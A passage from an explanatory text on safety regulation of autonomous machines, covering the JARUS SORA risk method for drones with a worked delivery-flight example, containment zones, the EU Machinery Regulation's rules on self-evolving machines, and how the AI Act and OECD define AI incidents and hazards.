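Most of the legal tests for automated cars compare the car with a human driver. For drones, aviation authorities use a method that starts from a fixed limit on deaths per flight hour and makes staying inside the approved area part of the safety assessment. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current edition, SORA 2.5. JARUS is an international group of aviation authorities that drafts recommendations on unmanned aircraft. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued its own version of the method in 2025. The method covers flights that are too risky for the lightly regulated "open" category but don't need the full certification of a manned aircraft.

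### A fixed limit on deaths

JARUS defines risk in the usual way, by the frequency and severity of an occurrence. Its definition of harm is much narrower than that of the car standards. It counts only fatal injuries to third parties on the ground or in the air, so a pedestrian's broken arm is excluded. JARUS uses deaths because authorities nearly always find out about them, which makes the figures reliable. It leaves privacy, environmental damage and financial loss to other rules, and calls for a separate assessment of damage to critical infrastructure.

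JARUS sets the limit for drones at one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with manned aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly look out for each other, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to third parties than manned aviation does.

The glossary in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) defines a hazard as a potentially unsafe condition resulting from failures, external events, errors or a combination of these. A gust of wind can therefore create a hazard even when nothing is broken. The glossary defines safety as a state in which a "continuing process" keeps the risk to people or property on the ground acceptable, which is close to what Koopman and Widen want for cars. This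 definition includes property, although property is not part of the calculation.

EASA describes a third party as someone who gets no economic benefit from the flight and has no control over its risk. People who take part in the operation are not counted, but they must give informed consent. If authorities counted road deaths this way, Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cars that halve total deaths but double pedestrian deaths would look twice as dangerous, because lives saved inside the cars wouldn't be counted.

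### One flight through the steps

Suppose an operator wants to carry spare parts across a business district with a drone that is 2.5 metres wide and can fly at 30 metres per second. The district has up to 3,000 people per square kilometre by day and fewer than 500 at night.

JARUS scores the ground risk from the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density under the flight. Each point is roughly a tenfold change in risk, and operators can lower the score with precautions. The air risk has four classes, from *a* (almost no manned aircraft) to *d*. The class depends on factors such as altitude, nearby airports and whether the flight is over a town. In this example, the airspace starts in class *c*, and the operator can show that few aircraft fly there at night.

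| Step | Facts about the flight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk before precautions | 2.5 metres, 30 metres per second, up to 3,000 people per square kilometre | Class 6 |
| Credit for shelter | The drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house | Class 5 |
| Flying only at night | Fewer than 500 people per square kilometre | Class 4 |
| Air risk | Class *c*, lowered because few aircraft fly at night | Class *b* |
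| Assurance level | Ground class 4 and air class *b* | SAIL III |

SAIL stands for Specific Assurance and Integrity Level and runs from I to VI. It determines how thoroughly the operator must show that the drone will stay under control. JARUS states that the level itself is not a number, but the reasoning behind it is easy to follow. Suppose a crash in this district at night would kill someone once in 1,000 times. The drone may then go out of control once in 1,000 flight hours:

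1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 deaths per flight hour

About ten times as many people would be at risk by day, so the drone could be allowed to go out of control at most once in 10,000 hours.

At SAIL III the operator has to meet 17 safety objectives, such as trained crew and suitable maintenance, and demonstrate all but one of them to the authority. Only the objective on operating procedures requires the highest level of proof. Daytime flights would be SAIL IV, where four objectives require it. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), national authorities rely mostly on declarations about the drone's design up to SAIL III, while SAIL IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and the two highest levels require a type certificate.

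The method resembles the integrity levels in ISO 26262 but improves on them in two ways. The acceptable risk is written down, so anyone can object to it. The operator also cannot claim a lower risk because people on the ground might dodge the drone, whereas the makers of the German motorway lorry could build its obstacle detection to a lower standard because a pedestrian could step aside.

The table that combines ground and air risk also works differently from ISO 26262's. Each entry is the stricter of the levels that the ground class and the air class would require separately. A flight in air class *d* is always SAIL VI, even over an empty field. Low risk to people below therefore can't compensate for high risk to people in an aircraft. Koopman and Widen want safety constraints to work this way.

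### Containment: leaving the area counts as losing control

These scores hold only if the drone stays where the operator said it would. JARUS therefore requires the operator to define several zones. In normal flight the drone stays inside the "flight geography". A surrounding contingency volume gives it room to turn back. If it leaves the contingency volume too, it has to end its flight over a ground buffer. The drone should reach the area beyond the buffer only in a fly-away, when the crew can neither regain control nor bring it down.

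Under JARUS's definitions, a drone that leaves the operational volume (the flight geography plus the contingency volume) is out of control, even if it flies perfectly and hits nothing. The duty to stay inside that volume or end the flight is therefore part of the assessment itself. For cars, the equivalent duty to enforce the design limits is still disputed.

The operator must also consider the people beyond the buffer. The area to examine extends as far as this drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometres. JARUS gives almost the same example and concludes that the lowest of three levels of containment is enough if the area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the operational volume. A concert with 60,000 people would raise the requirement to the middle level.

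UK CAA's *COR*, the British aviation authority's version of these requirements, lets an operator meet the lowest level by showing that the drone will leave its volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. The British drone association's paper, ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), quotes JARUS's assumption that the system for ending the flight then fails one time in ten. Together these give the rate of fly-aways:

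1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per flight hour

To stay within one death per million hours, no more than one fly-away in 100 may kill someone.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures are independent. If a software crash sends the drone out of its volume and also disables the system for ending the flight, every such exit becomes a fly-away, and the true rate could be up to ten times higher. EASA has a stricter rule for places where the neighbouring area is much riskier than the approved one. The rule, as quoted in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), forbids any design in which a single failure of the drone, or of an external system it relies on, could take the drone beyond the buffer. San Francisco's robotaxis had no comparable protection when a power cut overloaded their remote staff.

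A hacker could also defeat both safeguards at once. EASA considered JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements disproportionate and removed them from its version, but it still recommends checking for vulnerabilities, particularly above SAIL III.

At the lowest level, the operator only has to declare that it meets the requirements, though the authority may ask for the evidence later. JARUS also warns authorities about operators who include places they don't intend to use in the operational volume to make the surrounding area appear safer.

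### What a pavement robot lacks

Containment works for drones partly because position is easy to measure. A drone compares its coordinates with a stored boundary without interpreting its surroundings, whereas a robotaxi has to recognise cones, tape and police officers to stay out of closed lanes.

The other advantage is that a flight can always end. If a multi-rotor drone at a height of 100 metres cuts its motors while flying at 20 metres per second, it hits the ground about 4.5 seconds later and, ignoring air resistance, 90 metres further on. That may kill someone, but the operator has already counted the people in the buffer when scoring the ground risk, so the assessment includes the danger of the fallback. When Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions, nobody had been required to count the patients whose ambulances they might delay.

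A delivery robot on a pavement can stop far more easily than a drone because it can't fall, but it doesn't meet the measurement condition. Although an operator can draw the robot's district on a map, a position error of two metres could put it in the road. Even with perfect positioning, most of what could go wrong happens inside the boundary, where the robot shares its space with people all day. Its limits also include hazards that coordinates don't reveal, such as ice and roadworks. Stopping can also cause harm, for instance on a dropped kerb.

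Drones have a milder version of the same problem. JARUS expects operators to look up scheduled outdoor events, but an unannounced protest could fill the business district at night. The drone would then be flying over thousands of people while still inside the area where it had permission to fly.

### Machines that learn: the EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 covers machines that work among people on the ground, such as warehouse and farm robots. Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that most of it applies from 20 January 2027. Machinery that reaches the EU market before then must comply with the 2006 directive the Regulation replaces.

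CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association, summarises the new requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. The machine must travel safely within a defined working area, including when it drives to charge its batteries, and it may rely on either physical borders or obstacle detection. It may also have a supervisor, who receives alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position.

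A machine can be kept safe by enclosing its work area or by having it detect obstacles. A fence round an orchard is like a drone's operational volume, and it keeps the robot in and most strangers out, whatever the software does. Obstacle detection is the only practical choice on a public pavement, but it fails if the software misses the obstacle. A person lying in long grass could be as hard for a mowing robot to detect as the pedestrian under Cruise's bumper was for the robotaxi.

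If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour or logic, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how it will behave later as well as when it is new. The car standards barely address this kind of hazard. Suppose an orchard robot initially keeps three metres away from pickers. After 500 closer passes without touching anyone, it learns to drive past at one metre, which saves time. Those 500 passes are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with contact as often as once in 170 passes. At that rate, the robot could hit up to 60 people over a season of 10,000 passes. It would be working as intended, and a test of the machine as sold would not have found the danger.

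Some learning systems also need third-party assessment. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of product that require it, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". But the testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, and says the term is interpreted far more broadly than many technologists would assume.

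The gap matters for an ordinary obstacle detector that learned to recognise people from photographs and stopped learning before the robot went on sale. Such a detector doesn't evolve in the everyday sense, but nobody wrote down the rules it follows and it can fail in ways its makers didn't foresee, which is presumably why the lawmakers wanted outside checks. Much of the software that keeps robots from hitting people could fall outside this category if the term excludes such detectors, but including them may force manufacturers to pay to have a component assessed that will never change. EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that European standards supply most of the Regulation's technical detail, so the people who draft them may end up deciding whether the term covers these detectors.

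### Harm without injury: the AI Act and the OECD

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems, including many that never move. It still defines risk as engineers do, by probability and severity, but the harm can be a violation of rights rather than a physical injury, as when a system unfairly rejects job applicants.

This is clearest in the Act's definition of a serious incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reproduces the version Parliament adopted in March 2024. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

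Perset and Aranda wrote their paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which needed common terms for reporting what goes wrong with AI. Their definition of an AI incident has a similar list of harms but a lower threshold. Any injury counts, including psychological harm, and so does any disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from developing or using a system, even if the system does not malfunction.

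The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could "plausibly" lead to an AI incident, including a near miss. Under Guide 51, a delivery robot is a hazard even while it stands in a shed. The OECD definition better fits the robot swerving towards a man with a pushchair, which would be a hazardous event under ISO 26262. Engineers and regulators who discuss "the number of hazards" could easily mean different things.

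Suppose an AI system steers the spare-parts drone. Aircraft have their own safety rules, so the comparison below tests only the wording of the definitions.

| Event | Harm under SORA | Serious incident under the AI Act wording | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone breaks a pedestrian's arm | No | Only if the injury is serious enough | AI incident |
| It misses a pedestrian by a metre | No | No | AI hazard |
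| It illegally films people in their bedrooms | No | Yes, if it infringes EU law protecting fundamental rights | AI incident |
| It cuts a district's electricity for two hours, with little damage and nobody hurt | No | No, because the disruption is reversible | AI incident |

Under the AI Act, an injury must be serious to count as a serious incident, but an infringement of obligations to protect fundamental rights need not be. One illegal recording could therefore be a serious incident, while a broken arm might not be. Perset and Aranda's own definition of a serious AI incident avoids this odd result by requiring a serious violation of rights.

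The disruption must also be "irreversible", so even if streets full of stalled robotaxis count as disrupted infrastructure, a traffic jam that clears the same day wouldn't qualify. The incident would count if a patient died because the jam delayed an ambulance, since the definition covers indirect harm, but it would be hard to prove that the jam caused the death.

The OECD's terms are too broad to be a good basis for deciding whether a machine may operate. SORA covers so few kinds of harm that an operator can calculate whether a flight is acceptable. Nobody could do the same for all the harms on the OECD's list, because that would require a common scale for a broken arm, an illegal recording and a power cut. The word "plausibly" also sets no probability threshold, so one drone operator might report every hard landing as a hazard while another reports only those close to people, and the more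 careful operator would look worse. That inconsistency is tolerable in a system for learning from mistakes, and the OECD page *Name it to tame it* explains that the definitions deliberately avoid being too prescriptive.

### Which arguments depend on roads

The comparison with a competent and careful driver depends heavily on having millions of people who do the same job as the machine on roads and leave crash records. JARUS had no equivalent human job to compare drone delivery with, so it used manned aviation. Whether that is the right comparison depends on what the drone replaces. Suppose a drone makes four deliveries an hour and only just meets the limit of one death on the ground per million flight hours. It would kill someone on the ground once in four million deliveries. If a van drives one mile per delivery, it would be involved in one death per 74 million deliveries, at the American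 average of one road death per 74 million miles. The drone could therefore meet its target and still be about 18 times as deadly per parcel. Drones should do better than the limit, since JARUS tried to make its assumptions conservative, but matching aviation doesn't guarantee that deliveries become safer.

Concerns about who bears the risk, by contrast, apply just as much away from roads. SORA protects third parties as a group, but its target doesn't limit how often a drone flies over the same people. An operator making 200 ten-minute flights a day along one route flies about 12,000 hours a year, for which the target allows 0.012 expected deaths. If 1,000 people live under the route, each bears a yearly risk of 1.2 in 100,000. Varying the route so that 100,000 people share the risk would make each person's risk a hundred times smaller, with the same number of expected deaths. Residents under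 the fixed route could reasonably object, much as people in the Tenderloin might object to robotaxis that obstruct their fire engines.

Regulators can already use traffic law to judge that a Waymo was wrong to pass a stopped school bus. Aviation has its own rules, which SORA doesn't replace. No equivalent code sets how closely an orchard robot may pass a picker, so the manufacturer has to propose a distance and defend it. The pickers know best how they move around the trees, so they should have a say in that distance before the robot starts learning its own.
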